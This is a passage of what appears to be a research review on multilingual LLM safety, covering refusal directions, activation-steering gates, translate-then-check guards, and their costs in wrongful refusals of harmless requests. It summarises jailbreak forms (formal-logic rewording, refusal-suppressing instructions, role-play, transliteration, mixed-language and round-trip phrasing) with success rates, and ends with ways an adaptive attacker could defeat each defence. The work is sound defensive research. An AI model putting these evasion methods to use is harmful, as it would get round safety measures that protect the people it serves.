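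Oppong and colleagues think that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal, which is closer to Aziz and colleagues' position than their numbers support. They cite the literal and localised directions within each language, which are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. However, both directions start from the same average of safe requests, which would make them similar even if the two sets of harmful requests had little in common. They also describe a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. This is better evidence, but it is only one case, and their native speakers otherwise rated Mistral's grasp of Swahili as weak.

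In Qwen and Mistral, a classifier trained on English requests was often confident that harmful Amharic requests were unsafe. It was also fairly confident about Swahili in Mistral, where the retained component is negative, but its confidence was often low for Hausa and Twi. Lower confidence could equally result from a shift in every score or from losing the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An AUC would have distinguished the two.

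To measure behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili counterpart. It averaged about 1%. The true refusal rate is surely higher, because models can refuse in many other ways. (Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 38.6%, though on different requests.)

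The models also struggled to write in these languages. Qwen answered Twi requests in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and AfriqueQwen inserted Bible verses into its Twi despite its extra training on African languages. The tokenizer splits Amharic into so many fragments that the splitting may distort the activations before any safety processing begins. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their evidence is correlational and limited to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

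### What a high AUC leaves open

A classifier could separate PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless requests with an AUC of 0.9 without relying on harm, because the two sets also differ in topic and tone. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that, across 11 models, texts from different subject areas form clusters that a linear classifier can tell apart. A direction that distinguishes weapons from cooking would give a high AUC in any language in which the model recognises the words for weapons. Machine translation could add further differences, for example by rendering the two sets in different styles.

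Aziz and colleagues compared their directions with a random one calibrated on the same examples, and theirs always did better, so calibration alone doesn't produce the result. The comparison doesn't rule out topic as an explanation, because a random direction has no particular connection to topic.

A model may encode that a request is harmful without this affecting its answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after it. Activations at the first position clustered by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second by whether the model refused. The two groupings didn't always match. Steering along the two corresponding directions had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish them.

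The choice of token alone could therefore make two studies disagree. Measurements at the last added token could show harmful and harmless Yoruba requests mixed together merely because the model answers both. Aziz and colleagues measured at the final token of the prompt, while Wang and colleagues chose the token and layer with the strongest effect on refusal, so they may have measured at different positions.

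The layer also matters. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found almost no safety signal in the early layers of three models. In Qwen and Gemma, the signal peaked in the late layers for all eight languages. But the features they studied predict whether the answer will be harmful, so they reflect the model's decision rather than its recognition of harm. A model could recognise harm in the middle layers and settle on its response later.

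Steering experiments help because they change the model's behaviour instead of only reading its activations. But if adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse a Khmer request, this shows only that the later layers respond to the direction in Khmer, because a harmless request might have drawn the same refusal. Removing the direction is more informative. When Wang and colleagues removed it, Gemma answered many Yoruba requests that it had previously refused, so those refusals depended on the direction.

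### Comprehension, mistranslation and culture

A model can't recognise harm in a request it doesn't understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The other groups of models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages.

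The smaller models looked safer in lower-resource languages, apparently because they understood requests less well. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in these languages. With requests for copyrighted text excluded, the rate was similar for requests the models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) but fell for those they didn't (63.8% and 53.7%). Refusals made up 70.1% of harmless answers in English, but between 23.3% and 60.8% in the other languages. These are only associations, since the comprehension test and the answers came from separate runs.

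This complicates the case that models still recognise harm in low-resource languages. Most models in the activation studies are in the same size range, and a model might pick out the word for "explosive" in an Amharic request without understanding what the person wants. Picking out that word could be enough for a high AUC.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers without looking at activations at all. They collected 1.9 million replies to the MultiJail requests from 61 configurations of commercial models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings. Then they fitted a model from educational testing, which treats each configuration as a student and each request as an exam question:

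P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the configuration's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. The difficulty has three parts: β for the request in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ for anything that makes this request harder in this language. α measures how sharply the request distinguishes safe configurations from unsafe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. With α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 0.5, a configuration answers safely in English 92% of the time. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1 in another language, this rate falls to 62%.

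Zhang, Patel and colleagues considered three causes.

- *Weaker safety in particular languages.* GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok ones, were least safe in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and an audit put failures of comprehension at only 2.2% of its replies.
- *Mistranslation.* Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered in extreme cases. One MultiJail translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible.
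- *Cultural mismatch.* Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. Some used American slurs, for instance, and others sounded less threatening in the new language.

High-τ requests were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and requests about theft and weapons were overrepresented among them. The configurations were also less consistent in low-resource languages, often refusing a request on some of ten attempts and answering it on others. This inconsistency would be expected if the harm signal were present but close to the threshold, though a model that only partly understood the request might behave the same way.

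### Comparing the measures on the same requests

Each side may be right about some combinations of model and language. Swahili retains 27% of the English gap in Llama but a negative percentage in Mistral, so resource level alone can't determine whether a model recognises harm. The gate's results vary just as much. It works well for Gemma in Swahili but badly for Qwen in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may need new training because the separation is too weak.

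One experiment could distinguish between the cases. It would use the same models and languages throughout, with requests written by native speakers, and pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a question about making a pesticide bomb could be paired with one about storing pesticide safely. The experimenters would first check that the model understands each request. They would then calculate the silhouette and the AUC along two directions, the English one and one fitted to a separate set of requests in the language being tested. Finally, they would steer the model and count how many harmful and harmless requests it refuses.

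| AUC, English direction | AUC, language's own direction | Interpretation | Expected result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The signal is present where English safety training can use it | A gate with a new threshold restores selective refusal |
| Near 0.5 | High | The signal lies along another direction | A gate works only with examples from the language |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | This layer has no usable linear signal | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together |

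If selectivity after steering followed the AUC rather than the silhouette, arguments based on low silhouettes would be much weaker. The main obstacle to testing this is the lack of suitable requests. According to Zhang, Patel and colleagues, no existing benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous items all at once. Even in MultiJail, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number.

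## What the defences cost ordinary users and operators

A defence that makes a model refuse more harmful requests in Khmer usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too. The defence may also delay answers or introduce grammatical errors. These problems mostly affect people who asked for nothing dangerous, because they send most of the requests.

Researchers disagree about how much refusal of harmless requests is acceptable. Faruna accepts a defence if it refuses fewer than 10% of them. Aziz and colleagues rank defences by selectivity, so a one-point rise in the refusal rate for harmless requests cancels a one-point rise in the rate for harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, tests each model on harmful prompts and matching harmless ones.

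### Harmless refusals per harmful answer prevented

The table applies the average refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues' study to a hypothetical service that receives 10,000 requests in a low-resource language, first with 1% of them harmful and then with 10%. The rates were 43.9% for harmful requests and 9.9% for harmless ones without steering, and 67.2% and 12.7% with the gate.

| Of 10,000 requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
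|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, no steering | 56 | 980 |
| 1% harmful, gate | 33 | 1,257 |
| 10% harmful, no steering | 561 | 891 |
| 10% harmful, gate | 328 | 1,143 |

At 1%, the gate prevents 23 harmful answers and adds 277 refusals of harmless requests, or about 12 for each harmful answer prevented. At 10%, the cost is about one for one. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the number of extra refusals per harmful answer prevented is

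(12.7 − 9.9)/(67.2 − 43.9) × (1 − p)/p ≈ 0.12 × (1 − p)/p,

which reaches 120 when one request in a thousand is harmful. The real share is unknown, and it probably differs a lot between services.

Selectivity does not account for the share of requests that are harmful. If that share is 1%, refusing one percentage point more of the harmful requests affects one request in 10,000, while refusing one point more of the harmless requests affects 99. An operator who picks the defence with the highest selectivity therefore treats one harmful answer as equal to 99 wrongful refusals. That weighting may be right for bomb-making instructions, but it seems excessive for an insulting joke.

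One version of Gemma's gate, fitted only to high-resource data, raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 70.3% to 84.3% and lowered the rate for harmless requests from 10.1% to 8.7%. A second version, which added 64 examples from the target language, raised the two rates to 90.8% and 11.3%. The second version is more selective, but if 1% of requests are harmful, it refuses 39 more harmless requests than the first for each additional harmful answer it prevents. An operator who finds that too many would be better served by the first version, despite its lower selectivity.

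The number of harmless requests refused for each harmful answer prevented also depends on the model and the language. With the 64 examples and 1% harmful requests, the gate refuses about 20 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and 4 in Llama. Within Qwen, the figure is about 4 in Swahili and 42 in Sinhala, though the Swahili figure is rough because it rests on only seven extra refusals among 500 harmless requests. In four of the 18 combinations of model and language, including Yoruba in Gemma, the gate reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. CAST, with its original training data, refuses about 140 more harmless requests on Llama for each harmful answer it prevents.

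Refusing a question asked in Sinhala is a bigger problem for someone who speaks only Sinhala than for someone who can ask again in English.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that ordinary safety training also carries a larger penalty in some languages than in others, and it checked whether poor translation of the test prompts could explain the difference. Translation quality scores differed by only about 0.06 between the best and worst languages, much less than the penalty did. Translating the models' replies back into English and judging them again changed the measured penalty by at most 0.07, and by almost nothing on average.

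Guards sometimes block more safe steps in one language than in another without making anyone safer. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test of guards for AI agents, Gemma 4 26B's rate of blocking safe steps was 3.6 percentage points higher when the user's instruction was in Amharic instead of English, but it caught no more of the unsafe steps.

### Damage to the text

Steering can also make a model write badly. The clearest evidence comes from *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, which tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and no chat training. At full strength, the steering vector built from English word lists often made their output incoherent, especially in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

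The likely cause is the mismatch of scale between languages described earlier. In Llama, the vector from negative to positive words has a length of about 24 when computed from Chinese words, slightly less from English words, and less than 5 from Javanese words. In Qwen, the length is about 1,150 for Chinese and less than 200 for Javanese. A push of ordinary size for English is therefore around five times the distance between positive and negative words in Javanese.

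The proposed remedy is to build one vector from word lists in 11 languages. The vectors for individual languages point in partly different directions, so combining them tends to give a shorter vector, which disrupts the models less. The best strength was 0.5 for the English vector and 0.75 or 1.0 for the combined one. This does not fully solve the problem. In Gemma-3-4B, the combined vector is about 5,000 long, compared with 2,000 for Javanese alone, and it also garbled the text at full strength.

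The combined vector didn't help much in Javanese either, at the strengths that worked best. Gemma wrote text with the intended sentiment and in the right language 37.9% of the time, compared with 37.8% with the English vector, and the other two models did slightly worse than with the English vector. When the models were supposed to write in Javanese with the English vector, Gemma did so only 66% of the time, Qwen 49% and Llama 30%. There are no matching figures for unsteered text, so the models' weak Javanese may explain part of this. The study recommends adjusting the steering strength for each language.

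The mismatch of scale could well affect refusal too, because operators compute both the refusal direction and its strength from English or other high-resource data. But the mismatch may be smaller for refusal, since in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* the difference vector between harmful and harmless requests was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long in English as in the Indian languages. The rates of broken text in the sentiment experiments can't be applied to refusal steering, because those experiments steered many layers at once and refusal experiments usually steer one. But the sentiment experiments changed only selected neurons, because changing whole layers often produced gibberish in Qwen and Llama, while refusal steering normally changes the whole activation.

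Broken text also matters less in a refusal than in an answer to a harmless question. A garbled reply to a request for a weapon reveals little, but someone asking about a fever needs to understand the reply. Unconditional steering risks garbling the answer to every harmless request, while the gate adds the direction only to those it mislabels. How often the gate causes garbled answers is unknown, because Aziz and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't measure whether the model writes grammatically.

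### Steering refusal and language together

An operator may need two pushes at once, one toward refusal and one to keep the reply in the user's language, since some of these methods make models drift into English. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested such combinations on nine models, with nine target languages and 14 behaviours that included refusing and not refusing. Their gates set the strength of each push instead of deciding whether to push. At every layer and token, the strength is

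α = w·h + b,

where h is the current activation and training sets w and b. The steering directions stay fixed. Gurgurov and colleagues trained the gates for language and behaviour together, so that each one learned to work while the other was active.

They scored each reply on its language, on the behaviour and usually on whether it still answered the question. They combined these scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. They also tested two Llama models on general knowledge and reasoning.

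| | Combined score | Accuracy on knowledge tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | not applicable | 70.7 |
| Written instruction in the prompt | 72.4 | not reported |
| Two pushes of constant strength | 49.6 | 41.6 |
| Two gates trained together | 82.5 | 63.9 |

Constant steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.2% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. The gates avoided most of this loss but still lowered scores by about seven points across the knowledge tests. Gates that were trained separately and then used together had a combined score of 64.8, so part of the benefit came from training them together.

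These results probably overstate the damage from refusal steering alone, because Gurgurov and colleagues pushed at every layer and in two directions. With a single constant push, accuracy on the knowledge tests was 62.3%. The benefit of the gates may be smaller in low-resource languages, none of which they tested. On prompts in seven languages that the gates had not seen in training, the gates' combined score was 68, compared with 79 for a written instruction. An operator whose users write in such languages could instead ask the model to reply in the user's language, which requires no setup.

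### Delay and price

The gate lengthens an answer by about 2% at most. Translation adds more overhead, because a second model has to write out every request in English. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1 translated each question before Qwen3-4B reasoned about it. Translation cost $0.00184 per question, nearly half of the $0.00385 total, which was about twice the cost without translation.

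At that price, translating 10,000 requests costs $18.40. If the safety check then prevented 23 harmful answers, as the gate does in the example above, translation would cost about 80 cents per harmful answer prevented. Most operators would probably worry more about refusing harmless requests than about this bill.

Translating with an open model can be cheaper still. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B took 0.335 hours to translate a million English tokens on one graphics card, down from 0.835 hours before optimisation. At that rate, ten thousand requests of 100 tokens each would take about 20 minutes, or roughly a dollar if the card rents for $3 an hour. But this was bulk translation of training documents out of English, and the operator of a live service also pays for the hours when its hardware is idle.

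Delay is harder to estimate because the available studies timed other tasks. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) timed five language models translating test items from English into Thai. The difference in translation time between models grew with the length of the text, reaching 42.7 seconds per conversation for items from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Reasoning before the translation made up 73% of one model's output. For a live check, an operator would do better with a translator that skips this step.

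The guard adds much less delay. *BabelSafe* (2026) timed several guards on one A100 graphics card. A check took 0.053 seconds with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 0.111 with the 8-billion version and 0.279 with the 12-billion Llama Guard 4. *Opir* (2026) describes smaller models meant to classify a text in under 10 milliseconds. An operator can hide part of the delay by letting the main model start its answer during the check and withholding the text until the request passes.

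Speakers of low-resource languages are at a disadvantage even before any defence is added. In the sentiment study, an average test prompt took 8.5 tokens in English and 13.7 to 15.5 in Hausa, depending on the model. Providers usually charge by the token, so the same prompt costs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much to process in Hausa.

### Access and data

Only the developer of a closed model can steer it or edit its weights, but customers can still use translators and guards. They could also run a small open model alongside the closed one and screen requests with the gate's classifier, but, like a guard, this would require hardware for a second model.

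The methods also need different data. The table lists what their developers used, which may be more than the minimum.

| Defence | Access needed | Data about harm | Data in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator and English guard | Text only | None, if the guard already exists | None, if a translator covers the language |
| Trained multilingual guard (CREST) | Text only | English safety data translated into 13 languages | None |
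| Steering every request | Activations | 128 harmful and 128 harmless English requests | None |
| Clamping | Activations | 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests | None |
| Gate | Activations | 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of ten languages | None, or 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests |
| Removing the language component | Activations | None | Ordinary text (7,500 translated problems) |
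| Mapping onto English (INCLINE) | Activations | None | 500 sentences with English translations |
| Sparse Weight Editing | Weights | Harmful and harmless questions in English | Translations of those questions |
| Soteria | Weights | Harmful questions with harmful answers | Five simple tasks, translated |

The gate needs 64 examples, which Aziz and colleagues made with Google Translate. An operator without native speakers would also have to use machine translation, but would depend on it less than in translate-then-check, because the operator translates the 64 requests only once and can pay someone to correct them.

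Bansal and Mishra's guard needs no examples from most of the 100 languages it covers, but this shifts the work to whoever trains it, who needs harmless as well as harmful text in each training language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard trained at first on data in which only the harmful half had been translated. The guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near-total confidence. Balancing harmful and harmless examples in every language corrected this.

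## Whether the defences hold against deliberate attacks and realistic language

Most of the evidence for steering comes from undisguised English requests, machine-translated in full. An operator will also face people who disguise harmful requests, and ordinary users who mix two languages in a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate a concrete defence, and Aziz and colleagues write that their gate doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial prompts.

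Studies that report recovered refusals on translated requests mostly treat language as the variable that matters. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) argue in *Minionese* that the form of the request also matters, because each form gets past a model's refusals in a different way. If they are right, a defence could close the gap in refusals between languages on translated benchmarks but not in practice.

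*AnchorRep* (2026) presents a defence, built on an English refusal direction, against attacks that transfer between models, but its multilingual check used 100 harmful prompts translated into Spanish and Chinese. Mistral-7B had answered 12% of the Spanish prompts harmfully, and the defence closed that gap. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), pruning weights similarly reduced harmful responses in every model and in all nine languages into which the researchers translated the requests. Neither result shows how well these methods work when someone attacks in Spanish.

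### Two kinds of attack in ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) ran the broadest test of attacks. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, two standard English collections, and gave them to six models in ten languages. They sent each request in three forms, which were plain, rewritten in formal logic, and surrounded by instructions that discourage refusal. The table averages their HarmBench results over four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and three that they class as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

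| Unsafe answers (%), high-resource / low-resource | Plain request | Formal logic | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 / 5.8 | 56.1 / 59.8 | 21.4 / 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.4 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1 / 36.3 | 69.5 / 27.2 | 94.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.8 / 30.2 | 53.5 / 38.5 | 97.3 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 / 49.7 | 64.5 / 37.5 | 92.9 / 71.2 |
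| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 / 40.2 | 60.1 / 43.2 | 42.9 / 84.8 |

On plain requests, low-resource languages were less safe than high-resource ones in five of the six models. Under attack, high-resource languages were less safe in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. In Atil and colleagues' ranking across all the models, English was the safest language on plain requests but the least safe under the formal-logic attack. But the reversal didn't appear in either closed model, and the added instructions reduced Llama-3.1-70B's safety about twice as much in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

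Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand high-resource languages better and so follow the attack better. They leave invalid replies out of the unsafe rate, which may make the reversal look larger than it is. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 17% of plain Swahili requests but 12% of the formal-logic ones. The attack probably confused the model rather than making it more careful. That confusion protects people for now, but the protection would disappear as models improve in Swahili.

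Every defence that relies on the model's safety in English has a problem when an attack works better in English. Under the added instructions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 94.5% of English requests unsafely and 60% of Telugu ones, so a defence that made the model treat Telugu exactly like English would make it less safe. The risk seems greatest for removing the language component, which is documented to improve comprehension and reasoning in other languages and would therefore also help the model follow the attack. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. Translating a disguised Telugu request into English leaves the disguise in place, so the result depends on how well the guard handles disguised requests in English. Adding the refusal direction is less vulnerable, because it can push an activation further toward refusal than the English version of the request would be.

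### A self-check and a filter on the answers

Atil and colleagues also tested two defences, neither of which uses steering. One prompts the model to check its own answer for harm. They report its effect as a percentage change in the unsafe rate. Converting some of their HarmBench figures back into rates shows how much the effect varied.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Without self-check | With self-check |
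|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bengali, added instructions | 82.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, English, formal logic | 61.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali, added instructions | 72.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English, added instructions | 94.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, English, added instructions | 47.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English, plain request | 11.5 | 27.5 |

The prompt helped GPT-4o a lot but small models very little, probably because it relies on the model to follow instructions. In two of these rows, it made the results much worse. Languages that were less safe before the self-check generally remained less safe after it.

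The other defence is a small classifier that reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Atil and colleagues trained it only on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests. Its best F1 was 0.87 on answers to the formal-logic attack and 0.89 on answers to the added instructions, but 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests. In that last case, 45% of the answers it flagged were acceptable.

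Performance is better under attack partly because about 64% of the answers to the added instructions were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every answer would already have an F1 of 0.78. Even so, a filter on answers has an advantage, because the attacker disguises the request, which is not part of the filter's input. The same reasoning favours translating the reply as well as the request for an English guard.

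### An English direction against a role-play attack

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports the most direct test of steering under attack. It steers with an "assistant axis" rather than the refusal direction. The axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays a character. Adding this axis to the model's activations should counter attacks that ask the model to play someone without scruples.

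One study computed an axis in each of 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, then attacked the model with the 315 MultiJail requests in nine languages, each preceded by a translated role-play instruction. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. At the strongest steering setting reported, this fell to 22.9%.

An axis computed from English worked almost as well as one computed from the language of the request (a native axis). The native axis led to harmful help less often at every steering strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest, where it was 1.8 percentage points. With strong steering, the two axes had similar effects. A defender therefore has little reason to prefer a native axis, although Yoo and colleagues stress that the choice of language matters for behaviour. Building a native axis requires translated role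 descriptions, many generated answers and a judge, and it gains very little.

This is surprising given how much the axes differ. Their cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. Ivanova found the same pattern in Bashkir, where an English direction changed behaviour despite barely matching the Bashkir one. But the comparison pools nine languages, so the average could hide a larger disadvantage in Swahili.

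Yoo and colleagues also scaled the steering strength to the typical size of activations in each language, which avoids the scale mismatch that damaged text in the sentiment experiments. Steering can also weaken safety. Pushing the model away from the assistant axis raised the rate of harmful help to 57.7%.

A fixed minimum score transferred to other languages much less well than the direction did. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state scored below a minimum calibrated in English. A rule like Faruna's clamping would therefore alter ordinary answers in all of them, most strongly in the low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues measured the scores but not how the rule would change the answers. They also report no results for harmless requests, so it is unknown how the steering that produced the drop to 22.9% affects those requests. The steering results come from one model and rely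 on an automated judge that no human checked.

### Mixed languages, other scripts and odd phrasing

Ifebi and colleagues built Minionese from 385 AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless version of the same structure. They used Google Translate to produce four kinds of input in 18 languages, which they sorted into four resource tiers:

- full translation;
- mixed language, in which only the words that make the request harmful change language;
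- transliteration, in which the translated request appears in another alphabet;
- translation-like phrasing, which comes from translating into the language, back into English and into the language again.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. When requests were fully translated, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of them in the top tier of languages, 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Transliteration had its largest effect in better-resourced languages with their own scripts. Llama failed to refuse 99% of requests in romanised Hindi, compared with 15% in ordinary Hindi, and Aya failed to refuse 98% in romanised Korean, compared with 14% in ordinary Korean. When requests mixed English with Yoruba or Zulu, Llama failed to refuse 82% and 85% respectively, less than with full translation.

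Some of the transliteration results look like artefacts. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanising it should change little beyond the accents. Yet Qwen's non-refusal rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. Ifebi and colleagues treat such drops as evidence that script determines how vulnerable a language is, but a fault in preparing the text would be a simpler explanation for this one.

Ifebi and colleagues did not test any defences, and no study appears to have tried activation steering or removal of the language component on these inputs. Which defences would fail has to be inferred from how each one works.

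X-Guard sends any text it identifies as English to the guard without translating it. A mixed-language Minionese request is mostly English, so the guard could receive harmful words it doesn't recognise. Translating every request, whatever its apparent language, would avoid this.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) comes closest to testing that idea, using spoken requests. Its defence is a prompt that tells an audio model to restate mixed-language speech as a coherent English request and confirm the intent before answering. Most models refused modestly more malicious requests, but the models also deflected noticeably more requests, including harmless ones. With heavier mixing and invented words, GPT's and Gemini's refusals of malicious requests dropped below the baseline. The restating step can evidently fail on messy input.

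A gate has a different problem, since its threshold is set for one language. In the earlier numerical example, harmful requests score 2 on average in English and harmless ones 0, and both score 1.5 lower in a low-resource language, so the best thresholds are 1 and −0.5. If a request written half in each language scores 0.75 lower than in English, the English threshold catches only 60% of harmful requests, while the low-resource threshold catches 96% but also flags 40% of harmless ones. A threshold between the two would work, but the operator would need examples of mixed text to find it.

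Removing the language component raises a similar issue. In the earlier example, Swahili activations differ from English ones by (0, 4), and the model refuses any request that scores above 2.5. Suppose mixed-language requests lie halfway between the two languages.

| Half-Swahili request | Score as it arrives | Language direction projected out | (0, 4) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (6, 3) | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
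| Harmless, (3, 3) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Projecting out the language component removes only as much of it as is present, so the model still answers the harmless request. Subtracting a fixed vector removes twice as much as it should, so the model refuses. However, subtraction preserved the harm signal better when harm and language overlapped, so an operator would have to weigh that benefit against refusals of harmless requests.

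Refusal rates can also depend on which part of a request is translated. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split 190 harmful requests into the instruction ("write a script") and the harmful content, and translated one part at a time. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the instruction was. In Chinese the difference was 2.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every arrangement. The harmful content is also longer than the instruction, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the effect.

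**Transliteration.** A translator built for Hindi in Devanagari script may misidentify romanised Hindi or leave it untranslated. Converting the text back to Devanagari first would probably help. Language averages computed from ordinary Hindi may also be wrong for romanised Hindi, because the tokens are different, so removal could take out the wrong part of the activation. An operator can easily fix this by romanising ordinary Hindi text automatically and computing new averages from it.

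Steering depends on whether the model still recognises the harm. Ifebi and colleagues argue that romanisation destroys the harm signal before it can trigger a refusal. If so, a gate would have nothing to detect. But this is a conjecture, because their layer-by-layer measurements come from full translations. It is also hard to reconcile with the danger they report. Llama's answers in romanised Hindi were probably not much use to an attacker unless it understood the requests, in which case its activations must contain some trace of their meaning.

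**Translation-like phrasing.** An extra round trip through English raised Aya's non-refusals in Korean from 14% to 51%. Such requests should be comparatively easy to translate for a guard, since a machine has already translated them into English once, although each pass can alter the meaning. A gate might need a new threshold, and removing the language component would leave the odd phrasing in place. If one more pass through a translator can add 37 points, benchmark results on machine-translated requests depend heavily on the choice of translator.

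### How the tests count answers

Ifebi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of AdvBench requests in Swahili, while Atil and colleagues report that the same model gave unsafe answers to 36%. The studies differ in several ways, most obviously in how they score confused replies. Ifebi and colleagues count anything that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, after discarding text that fails some basic checks on language and length. Atil and colleagues count only unsafe answers. A fluent but irrelevant reply therefore counts as a successful attack in the first study but not in the second. A judge that mistakes such a reply for a refusal would also make a defence look effective for breaking the model's output.

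Judges usually read translations of the answers. Ifebi and colleagues translated the answers into English and acknowledge that this works less well for the lowest-resource languages. Atil and colleagues had their judge read the original text because this was more accurate in preliminary tests. Native speakers checked 100 answers in every language except Swahili, with agreement between 0.70 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *AnchorRep* dropped automated judges for its multilingual test and classified all 1,200 replies by hand. The models often refused Spanish and Chinese prompts in English, and the defended models worded their refusals unusually.

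Refusals are easier to judge than harm. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, two automated judges agreed on 97.9% of refusal labels for the same Gemini replies, but one labelled 6.4% of the replies unsafe and the other 17.4%. In a later check of 185 replies, the judges matched the human labels on refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on unsafe help in 178 and 177.

Automated screening can also remove the most dangerous requests. Of the 17 requests about chemical or biological harm that reached Zhou and colleagues' screening stage, 14 dropped out because the judge returned no verdict on some versions of them. A defence could therefore do well on the remaining requests without being tested on the ones removed.

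The requests are often unlike anything a speaker would write. The mixed Japanese example in Minionese reads like a string of words translated one at a time. *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun* (2025) distinguishes inserting foreign words in their own script from writing both languages in one script, and describes the second as more natural. Better language may also make attacks more effective. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that conversations led by human translators drew harmful answers 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for machine-translated ones, though the humans also adapted to the model's replies.

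### An attacker who knows the defence

No published study appears to test whether steering or removal of the language component holds up across languages against an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts to it. Yoo and colleagues used one fixed role-play text. Atil and colleagues used an attack that its developers had tuned on GPT-4o without the self-check or the filter.

A deliberate attacker would look for the weakest step in the defence. Against translate-then-check, they could use wording that the translator renders as harmless but the model still understands. Against a gate, they could write a harmful request that scores just below the threshold. With Aziz and colleagues' gate, fooling the classifier would also weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Anyone with the same open model could build a similar gate from public data and practise on it. If the weights are public,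 the attacker can also run the model without the steering.

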